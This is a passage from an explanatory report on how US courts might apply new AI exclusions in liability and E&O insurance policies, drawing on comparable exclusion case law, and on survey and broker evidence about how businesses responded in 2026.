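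Insurers have won similar disputes. In 2017, a California appeals court applied a professional services exclusion to a pipeline explosion, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Energy Insurance Mutual Limited v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2017). The exclusions in *Practice Fusion* and *HotChalk v. Scottsdale* both used "arising out of, based upon or attributable to", almost the same words as Berkley's. In *HotChalk*, a federal appeals court upheld the denial of a D&O claim, as Carlton Fields' *Professional Services Exclusion Precludes Coverage for False Claims Act Suit* reports. *Practice Fusion* is an unpublished opinion, and California's rules generally bar lawyers from citing it as authority.

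The facts explain some of the difference. The alerts in *Practice Fusion* were themselves the wrongdoing, while the mistake in *Food Pro* was leaving a hole uncovered, which anyone could have done. A business contesting a denial under an AI exclusion should likewise have a better chance if its employees made an ordinary mistake that didn't depend on AI.

A business may also have a stronger claim if the loss had two separate causes. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man filed down the trigger of his pistol, then drove over rough ground with the gun in his hand. It went off and injured a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the California Supreme Court held that the policy still covered him because filing the trigger was an independent cause. Some insurers try to prevent this result by stating that an exclusion applies regardless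 of any other cause. The text of CG 40 47 published by PropertyCasualty360 doesn't include such a statement.

### The same pollution exclusion in five states

The best guide to how courts may divide over AI exclusions is the absolute pollution exclusion, which insurers began adding to CGL policies in the mid-1980s. It typically applies to injury arising out of the release of "pollutants", defined as almost any irritant or contaminant, which read literally includes paint fumes.

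| Case | State | What caused the injury | Did the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American States v. Koloms* (1997) | Illinois | Carbon monoxide from a faulty furnace | No |
| *Reed v. Auto-Owners* (2008) | Georgia | Carbon monoxide in a rented house | Yes |
| *Deni Associates v. State Farm* (1998) | Florida | Ammonia spilled from a blueprint machine | Yes |
| *MacKinnon v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (2003) | California | Pesticide sprayed at an apartment building | No |
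| *Belt Painting v. TIG* (2003) | New York | Paint or solvent fumes in an office | No |

Each decision came from the state's highest court. The Illinois judges considered why insurers had introduced the pollution exclusion, then limited it to traditional environmental pollution. The California judges reached a similar result by asking what an ordinary buyer would understand the exclusion to mean. The Florida and Georgia judges thought the wording was plain and enforced it. Landlords with much the same carbon monoxide problem could therefore be covered in Illinois but not in Georgia.

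A retailer in Illinois could argue that insurers introduced AI exclusions because they feared new kinds of loss, such as one faulty model injuring thousands of people, and that the exclusions shouldn't apply to a mistyped safety notice. The insurer would reply that "traditional environmental pollution" was already a familiar idea with decades of law behind it, and that nobody can say what a traditional AI injury is. That objection is fair, because a judge who wanted to limit CG 40 47 would have to come up with the limit.

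These disputes can also last for decades. In March 2026, an insurer asked a federal court in California to apply a pollution exclusion to dust from cutting stone countertops, about 40 years after the exclusion first appeared, according to Law360's *Insurer Says No Coverage Owed For Underlying Silica Exposure Lawsuits* (2026).

### When only part of a suit involves AI

In most states, a liability insurer that has a duty to defend must defend the whole suit if the policy might cover any part of it. A business can therefore argue that the policy may cover an allegation unrelated to AI, and that the insurer must then pay to defend the whole suit. Policyholder Pulse suggests using this argument when a suit combines claims about AI with claims of ordinary mismanagement or operational errors.

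In *Lionbridge v. Valley Forge*, a federal appeals court applied the Massachusetts rule that a complaint need only "roughly sketch" a covered claim to trigger the insurer's duty to defend, as Jenner & Block's *First Circuit Parses Underlying Complaint to Find Duty to Defend* explains. The rule still requires that no exclusion apply.

The insurer can defeat the argument by showing that the policy covers none of the allegations, and it may not need an AI exclusion to do so. On 27 February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of suits over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge found the suits alleged deliberate acts, while the CGL policies covered accidents. Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend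 Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits* says the judge applied California law and considered only the facts the plaintiffs had already alleged, without speculating about claims they might add.

Shumaker expects insurers to make the same argument about AI, that an injury was no accident because the business chose to deploy the technology. Policyholder lawyers dislike the Meta ruling, which Malone and O'Neill (2026) call potentially troubling in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* points out that most courts treat a deliberate act as an accident if the result was unexpected and unintended. The firm notes that the Delaware Supreme Court may yet take a different view.

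The ruling should matter less to an ordinary business that uses AI, because the plaintiffs accused Meta of deliberately exploiting children's psychological weaknesses. A shop that installs a chatbot to answer questions doesn't intend it to harm anyone.

A policyholder whose insurer must defend it may still have to pay part of the cost. In *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Supreme Court required an insurer to defend an entire suit that mixed covered and uncovered claims, but let it seek repayment of costs that related only to the uncovered ones. The Illinois Supreme Court refused repayment in *General Agents v. Midwest Sporting Goods* (2005) because the policy didn't provide for it. Many D&O policies don't require the insurer to defend. They reimburse defence costs and divide them between covered and uncovered matters, so a policyholder relying on one non-AI allegation may recover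 only part of its costs.

### Exclusions that swallow the cover

A business might also argue that an AI exclusion removes nearly all the cover the insurer sold it. If the policy covers the firm's work and the firm uses AI in almost all of that work, a literal reading of the exclusion would leave the firm paying premiums for very little. According to Policyholder Pulse, this argument may be especially strong for technology companies.

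*Crum & Forster v. DVO* (2019) supports the argument that an exclusion can't remove nearly all the cover a policy promises. DVO, an engineering firm, had an E&O policy that excluded claims arising out of a breach of contract. Professionals usually work under contracts, so almost any malpractice claim against DVO would also involve a breach. The federal appeals court in Chicago held, under Wisconsin law, that the exclusion made the professional cover illusory, and sent the case back for the trial judge to rewrite the policy in line with DVO's reasonable expectations.

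Judges can disagree about how to apply a broad exclusion, even within one state. In *Citizens v. Wynndalco* (2023), an Illinois company faced privacy suits over its part in supplying Clearview AI's facial recognition to the Chicago police. Its insurance policy excluded violations of a long list of laws on handling information, with a catch-all at the end. A federal court ordered the insurer to defend the company because a literal reading of the exclusion would remove much of the advertising and privacy cover the policy otherwise provided. Later that year, in *National Fire v. Visual Pak*, an Illinois appeals court declined to follow that decision and applied a very similar exclusion.

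The insurer's best reply to the argument that an AI exclusion makes cover illusory is that the policy still covers other claims. A retailer with CG 40 47 on its policy is still covered when somebody slips on a wet floor, so the policyholder's argument looks weak for most CGL policies. It's stronger against Berkley's exclusion in the E&O policy of a firm whose every service "incorporates" AI. Policyholder Pulse's *Narrowing the Professional Services Exclusion* made a similar complaint about *Practice Fusion*, warning that reading an exclusion too broadly could make D&O cover worthless.

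A firm's audit could help prove how much cover the exclusion removes. But the insurer might use the same audit to argue that the firm knew it relied on AI everywhere, bought the policy anyway, and so can't claim it expected more cover.

### What a new exclusion implies about older policies

Crawford and Lathrop GPM both infer that policies without an AI exclusion may cover AI losses, since insurers would hardly have needed a new clause if older policies already excluded them. *Pardee Construction* (2000) offers some support for this reasoning. In that case, a California appeals court compared an older ISO endorsement with a later version that covered only ongoing work, and held that the older one also covered finished work.

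The insurer can reply that it was only clarifying its original intention, which is the purpose PropertyCasualty360 gives for the ISO forms. Insurers can also cite *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), in which Judge Richard Posner wrote that using a revised clause to prove what the original meant would discourage companies from clarifying their contracts, much as using repairs to prove negligence would discourage repairs.

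The lack of an exclusion doesn't create cover either. During the pandemic, hotels in California argued that their property insurer should pay for closures because their policy had no virus exclusion. In *Inns by the Sea* (2021), an appeals court rejected that argument because the closures hadn't resulted from physical loss or damage, which the policy required.

CGL policyholders are in a better position than the hotels. Coverage A applies to bodily injury whatever caused it, so an injury caused by a chatbot's advice in 2025 falls under the 2025 policy, and the policyholder doesn't need to infer anything from the 2026 exclusion. That inference is more useful where the older wording is unclear, for example about whether "professional services" includes work that software did alone.

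### One fall under two policies

Suppose an engineering firm inspects a platform in a warehouse. Its engineer leaves a hatch open, and a warehouse worker falls through and breaks his back. He sues for $2 million, alleging that the engineer left the hatch open, that she had approved a guardrail that was too low, and that the firm's safety notice named the wrong platform. The firm had drafted the notice with a chatbot.

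The firm's CGL policy has CG 40 47. Its E&O policy, like many for design professionals, covers bodily injury caused by professional mistakes, but it also has Berkley's exclusion.

In most states, the CGL insurer should have to defend the firm. Leaving a hatch open is ordinary carelessness, and a jury could blame the fall on that alone. Even if the policy also excludes professional services, and therefore the guardrail allegation, the hatch allegation should still require the insurer to defend the whole suit.

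Whether the CGL insurer must pay the $2 million is harder to predict. If the worker never saw the notice, it didn't contribute to the fall, and CG 40 47 shouldn't apply. If he read it and thought his own platform was safe, the insurer has a reasonable argument in Florida, where a connection may be enough, and in Texas, because he might not have fallen without the error. In California, the firm could cite *Partridge* and call the open hatch an independent cause. The insurer would answer that the notice was dangerous only because the hatch was open, so the two causes weren't independent.

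A jury may award $2 million without saying which mistake caused the fall. The firm should ask its lawyers to have the jury state the cause separately, or it may need a second trial to settle who pays.

Berkley's wording is much worse for the firm. It extends to alleged use of AI, so the worker's allegation that the notice misled him might trigger the exclusion even if he never saw it. The insurer could also argue that the "Claim" is the entire lawsuit, so that one AI allegation removes cover for the guardrail too.

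The firm's best answer is that the suit would be almost the same without the notice, because the engineer approved the guardrail herself and the worker would have sued over it anyway. That argument is reasonable as far as the guardrail is concerned, but a court that followed the reasoning in *Practice Fusion* might well reject it. If the firm's design software also counts as AI, the insurer's case on the guardrail gets stronger, but so does the firm's argument under *DVO* that the exclusion makes its professional cover illusory.

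### What to do when a claim arrives

The business should report the claim promptly under every policy that might apply, including umbrella and excess policies and any vendor's policy that names it as an additional insured. Lowenstein Sandler's *Closing Coverage Gaps* (2024) draws this lesson from *Practice Fusion*, where the company could not recover any of its $118 million settlement under the D&O policy. The engineering firm, for example, should notify both its CGL and E&O insurers without first deciding which one is responsible.

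Missing the reporting deadline under a claims-made policy can end the claim, but many states let an insurer deny a claim for late notice under an occurrence policy only if the delay harmed the insurer.

Many claims-made policies also let a business report an incident before anyone sues. If the engineering firm learns of the fall in November and its E&O insurer will add an AI exclusion in January, it should report the fall before renewal, because a later suit may then come under the old policy. A later claim can also come under an earlier policy if it is related to an earlier matter, as in the Delaware Supreme Court's 2025 *Alexion* decision. National Law Review's *2025 Insurance Year in Review* explains that the court treated a securities suit as related to an earlier government subpoena, which put both in the earlier policy period. Alexion recovered less because it had only one limit, but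 a business whose later policy excludes AI might benefit from the same treatment.

For an occurrence policy, the business needs to establish when the injury happened. If customers breathed harmful fumes from 2025 into 2026, policies from both years may apply. The business should compare the full wording of each year's policy and check for a new AI clause. Agency Checklists (2026) describes a dispute in which two consecutive Blackboard policies had intellectual property exclusions that differed in an important way. The earlier exclusion had an exception for copyright infringement in advertisements.

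The insurer may respond with a reservation of rights, a letter agreeing to defend the business for now but keeping the right to refuse payment later. The business should answer in writing, and Lathrop GPM recommends getting a coverage lawyer's help. The reply can ask which words the insurer relies on and which facts connect AI to the injury, list the allegations that don't involve AI, and object if the insurer claims a right to repayment of defence costs that the policy doesn't mention. The business should also keep cooperating with the defence, since the insurer could otherwise accuse it of failing to cooperate, the complaint Retsel now faces.

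The business should also ask whether it can choose its own defence lawyer at the insurer's expense. The engineering firm's lawyer could affect cover by emphasising either the hatch or the chatbot, and the insurer paying that lawyer would be better off if the jury blamed the chatbot. California gives policyholders a right to independent counsel in some conflicts like this, but other states have different rules.

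The outcome may depend on good records, because the insurer normally has to prove that the exclusion applies. Shumaker advises businesses to know in advance which logs exist, what vendors must preserve and who can suspend the tool. For the safety notice, the engineering firm would need the prompt, the chatbot's draft, the version the firm sent and the name of whoever approved it. The prompt could show that the engineer typed the wrong platform number and the chatbot only repeated her mistake. The firm should ask the vendor to save its logs immediately, since vendors may delete them on a schedule.

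If the business writes to the vendor demanding an indemnity on the ground that the chatbot caused the accident, its CGL insurer may quote the letter in support of the exclusion. The business can instead write that the worker alleges the chatbot contributed, and reserve its position on whether it did.

Finally, a dispute has to be worth its cost. Mount Vernon had to pay the real-estate agency's legal fees, but in many states a policyholder that wins still pays its own lawyers unless the insurer acted in bad faith. Spending $150,000 to recover $100,000 makes little sense. Spending $150,000 makes more sense if the insurer has refused to defend a $2 million suit, because the business needs those defence costs paid long before a jury reaches a verdict.

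## What businesses are known to have done

The public evidence on how businesses responded to AI exclusions in 2026 is mostly indirect. Surveys record what businesses want to buy, and brokers and insurers describe what they see customers doing. Policies, contracts and records of purchases would show more, but most are private.

### What businesses say they want

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) describes a survey of insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies. Munich Re asked executives about AI as well as cyber risk in its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026). The broker Gallagher (2026) surveyed businesses about AI, and *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist* (Recamara, 2026) reports on a separate Gallagher survey of US business owners.

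| Survey | Date | Sample | Main result on insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Association | February 2025 | 600 people with a say in their company's insurance, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US | Over 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks; over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more |
| Munich Re | December 2025 | More than 9,500 respondents in 20 countries | 63% of executives wanted to buy insurance against AI risks |
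| Gallagher, AI adoption | Published February 2026 | More than 1,200 businesses worldwide, plus a sample of insurance professionals | One in five insurance professionals had a client with an AI-related loss |
| Gallagher, business owners | Published June 2026 | 1,000 US business owners | 94% worried that their insurance might not cover a particular event or loss |

All the sponsors, or their members, earn money when businesses buy insurance, and Munich Re also sells AI cover. The 94% figure isn't specific to AI, since an owner worried about floods would also have said yes.

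The press release for the first survey, the Geneva Association's *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover* (2025), makes the result sound broader than it is. Everyone in the sample already used generative AI at work and had bought or renewed business insurance in the previous three years. The survey took place five months before ISO announced its exclusions, so the respondents weren't reacting to them.

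Most respondents also had in mind a different kind of cover from the one CG 40 47 removes. When asked which generative AI risks they wanted to insure, more than half chose cybersecurity, the most popular answer. Their second choice, liability to customers and suppliers, is closer to the claims that CG 40 47 excludes.

News reports give different sources for the 63% figure. Araullo (2026), in *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage*, credits Munich Re's cyber survey, while Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, credits the Tech Trend Radar, a companion report by Munich Re and its insurance subsidiary ERGO. The cyber survey is the more likely source. Alongside the 63%, Rosanes reports that 57% of companies use AI and 23% of executives expect it to do harm, and both figures also appear in Risk & Insurance's account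 of the cyber survey, *Executives Say Their Companies Are Not Adequately Protected Against Cyberattacks* (2026).

### Why willingness to pay doesn't measure purchases

The Geneva Association asked, "How much extra would you be willing to pay for Gen-AI-related coverage?" Respondents chose a range, such as 10–20% of what their organisation already spent on insurance. Their answers didn't commit them to buying anything, and the question didn't specify a policy's limit, retention or exclusions.

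Suppose the invented retailer spends $200,000 a year on insurance, and its finance director honestly answers that it would pay 10% more, or $20,000. She could still turn down the AI policy in the earlier example, which offered $2 million of cover for $40,000 a year. She might also reject a $20,000 policy after reading its exclusions.

Jia and colleagues call the stated willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. They still see it as a strong sign that businesses would pay something extra for AI cover, which seems fair.

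Their other measure of demand was the number of businesses that believed their current policies already covered generative AI risks. More than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed this. This measure is harder to accept, because a business that thinks it is covered has less reason to buy more cover. Many of these firms may have been right in February 2025, when most policies didn't mention AI. A firm that still believes it, and hasn't read its renewal since, could now be wrong.

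In Gallagher's survey of business owners, 53% named flooding as a top weather threat but only 30% had flood insurance, according to Recamara. So at least 23% of the owners named flooding as a top threat but had no flood insurance. The gap between concern and purchases could easily be larger for AI. Flood insurance has existed for decades and a business can look up its flood risk on a map, while AI cover is newer and its risks are harder to estimate.

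Cyber insurance also shows that rising interest in a survey is a poor forecast of an insurer's sales. In the Munich Re survey, 43% of executives said their company was considering a cyber policy and would very likely buy one, up from 35% in 2021 and 2022. Yet Munich Re also says that growth in cyber premiums has slowed over the past three years. This doesn't prove that the executives didn't buy policies, because premiums depend on prices as well as on the number of buyers.

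Some of those executives may never have had the chance to buy cyber insurance. Only 52% said anyone had ever offered it to their company, according to Risk & Insurance.

### What brokers and insurers said in autumn 2026

By autumn, people in the insurance market were saying that customers had done little. Erin Kenneally told Hinton in November that most companies had not bought AI policies and had lost cover without knowing it, often without notice. Her company serves underwriters, so it benefits if the market for AI insurance grows.

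On 29 October, Lucas (2026) warned brokers in *Your clients think cyber covers their AI risk* that cyber policies usually don't cover it. Two weeks later, Lucas (2026) told them in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most of their clients hadn't checked their cover. The second article's keywords include Testudo, which sells AI policies. Both articles appeared in Insurance Business, a trade magazine whose readers include the brokers who would arrange any new cover.

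Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reported in October that brokers were urging businesses to check whether their policies still covered AI risks. This suggests that most clients had not yet checked, though brokers have an interest in raising the subject either way.

The claim that most companies had not bought an AI policy is plausible. Testudo launched its policy in January 2026 and HSB introduced its endorsement in March, so many businesses would have had only one renewal at which to consider either. Whether most had checked their cover is harder to assess, because a broker knows which clients have asked about AI but not which have asked a lawyer or read the policy themselves.

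Coalition added its AI endorsement to its standard cyber policy in 2025, according to Lerner, so a customer that has renewed since then may have cover for deepfake payment fraud without having shopped for AI insurance. Counting only separate AI policies would therefore understate how many businesses have some affirmative AI cover, though cover added this way would not replace the cover that CG 40 47 removes.

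A business that relies on its cyber policy may also be relying on the wrong precautions. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%), according to Hinton. Controls such as stronger passwords and software updates keep intruders out, but they don't stop an authorised chatbot from giving bad advice. The exact percentage matters less than this explanation, because public incidents are not the same as insurance claims and Kenneally decided herself which controls would have helped.

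One in five of Gallagher's insurance professionals reported having a client with an actual AI-related loss. A broker with 300 clients could answer yes if only one of them had such a loss, so the result doesn't mean that one in five businesses had one.

The result is also weak evidence about the new exclusions. Gallagher published it on 23 February 2026, less than two months after the ISO forms took effect, so most of the losses probably predate the forms. Older gaps in cover, retentions and limits could explain why insurance fully covered only slightly more than half of the losses. Souter reports in *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* that some respondents thought existing wording came from a "pre-AI world".

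In Gallagher's *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*, 40% of respondents each expected new AI policies and specialised endorsements, and 35% expected AI exclusions. In its written report, Gallagher thought a market-wide change in wording was unlikely unless AI claims or lawsuits rose sharply, but insurers filed exclusions without waiting for such a rise.

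### How often businesses faced an exclusion

A business with no AI exclusion in its renewal had no terms to negotiate or lost cover to replace. If few insurers used their new exclusion forms, low sales of AI cover could mean that few businesses needed it yet, not that they neglected the problem.

In Gallagher's February report, Paige Cheasley, who leads its technology practice in Canada, expected AI exclusions in E&O and general liability policies but had not yet seen anything specific. By April, her colleague John Farley saw a few US insurers starting to use ISO's exclusion forms, which are for the US market.

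Bolivar reports in *Amwins outlines impact of AI on 2026 market conditions* that many insurers had begun introducing AI exclusion wording. Amwins is a wholesale broker that places surplus-lines cover, so it may see more of these exclusions than other brokers. It also benefits when standard policies leave gaps. At the end of July, panellists on a webcast by the broker Willis said explicit AI exclusions were still rare in D&O insurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026).

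At least one actual policy contained an AI exclusion by March. Haynes Boone says the broad wording it criticised came from an actual policy, but does not say whether the policyholder tried to change it.

Rosanes (2026), in *Why AI risk management starts with a written policy*, describes exclusions that insurers attached "quietly at renewal". Many states require an insurer to notify a customer when it reduces cover, but a notice is easy to miss among a long list of endorsements. Some businesses may therefore have accepted an AI exclusion by renewing, without deciding to bear the risk themselves.

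Prices are another clue to how much bargaining power businesses had. Average commercial premiums fell by 1.2% in the first quarter of 2026, the first drop since 2017, according to a Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers survey reported in Insurance Journal's *'Decisive Sign of a Softened Market'* (2026). Falling prices suggest that insurers were competing for customers, which would make them more likely to give up an exclusion. But the broker IMA's *Property & Casualty* notes that premiums for general liability, umbrella and commercial motor insurance were still rising. Insurers have filed many of their AI exclusions for general liability and umbrella policies, so buyers probably had less leverage over those exclusions.

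### Large and small companies

Larger companies seem better placed to respond. Premiums fell by 2.7% for large accounts and 1.9% for medium ones in the first quarter, but rose by 1.1% for small accounts. A large company can also afford a risk manager and a coverage lawyer to read its renewal, and may already own a captive insurer.

Small firms are also less willing to pay. In the Geneva Association survey, over 70% of firms with more than 50 employees would pay at least 10% extra for generative AI cover, compared with under 40% of firms with up to 20 employees. Jia and colleagues suggest that small firms are more sensitive to cost and see less risk. An extra 10% from a small firm that spends $4,000 a year on insurance is also only $400, which may be too little to interest an insurer that has to assess the firm's AI first.

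AI rose from tenth to second in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of business risks, and reached the top three for smaller companies as well as large and mid-sized ones (Allianz, 2026). But many small firms have too little insurance even for familiar risks. Hiscox, which insures small businesses, found in 2025 that 77% of those in the US were underinsured, according to Recamara. A contractor in that position might sensibly buy a higher general liability limit before an AI policy.

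The law firm Reed Smith, which advises policyholders, attended the June 2026 conference of Airmic, the UK association for risk managers, which had more than 2,000 delegates. The firm's *What we heard at AIRMIC 2026* (2026) reports that participants in a session on gaps in cover heard that some buyers didn't know which products were available. Participants also asked whether a new product would close more gaps than it opened. They generally preferred to extend existing policies, but thought that AI risks such as invented output and IP infringement needed new policies.

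The largest AI developers may want more insurance than insurers will sell them. According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds and is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Anthropic makes AI models, so its choices are weak evidence of how a hospital or retailer would respond to an exclusion.

### Evidence for each advised step

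There is some indirect evidence that businesses audited their AI use. In Gallagher's AI survey, 93% of businesses said they understood AI risks quite well or very well, and 46% had appointed an AI ethics officer. Fewer than half had adopted a formal framework for managing AI risk or a plan for responding to AI incidents. *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026) reports that between 43% and 56% of firms had taken each of several such precautions.

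These precautions could help a business list its AI uses, but they are not an insurance audit. A company can have an ethics officer who has never seen its CGL policy. And a small firm could list its three AI tools in an afternoon without adopting a formal framework.

The evidence for the other steps is thinner still.

| Advised step | Evidence that businesses took it |
|---|---|
| Audit AI use | About half of the firms in Gallagher's survey had taken related precautions, but the results don't show how many compared their AI uses with their policies |
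| Negotiate the exclusion | No public example seems to exist of a business that got one removed or narrowed |
| Shift risk to vendors | CoreWeave gave a customer a broader indemnity than the main AI vendors offer, but nothing links this to an AI exclusion |
| Buy AI-specific cover | ElevenLabs and Barker have it, but both sell services built on AI |
| Keep the risk | Anthropic paid a settlement itself; other businesses may be keeping the risk without knowing it |
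| Use a captive | Law firms recommend it, but none of the surveys or broker reports above gives an example |
| Contest a denied claim | No ruling on an AI exclusion, or lawsuit over one, seems to have become public by December 2026 |

Lawsuits usually leave a public record, so the lack of examples means few businesses can have sued over an AI exclusion by December. It is only weak evidence of how often negotiation worked, because negotiation leaves almost no public record.

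US listed companies describe their main risks in annual reports, and one that had lost important AI cover might mention it there. But many companies already warn in these reports that insurance may not cover every loss, and another such warning wouldn't show how the company responded. Sales figures from AI insurers would be more useful, especially if they separated AI vendors from ordinary businesses replacing lost cover.

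Large brokers see thousands of renewals from many insurers, so they could probably help most by publishing how many of their clients received an AI exclusion in 2026, how many objected and how many got it changed. Figures from even one broker would give businesses a much better idea of whether it was worth asking for a change.
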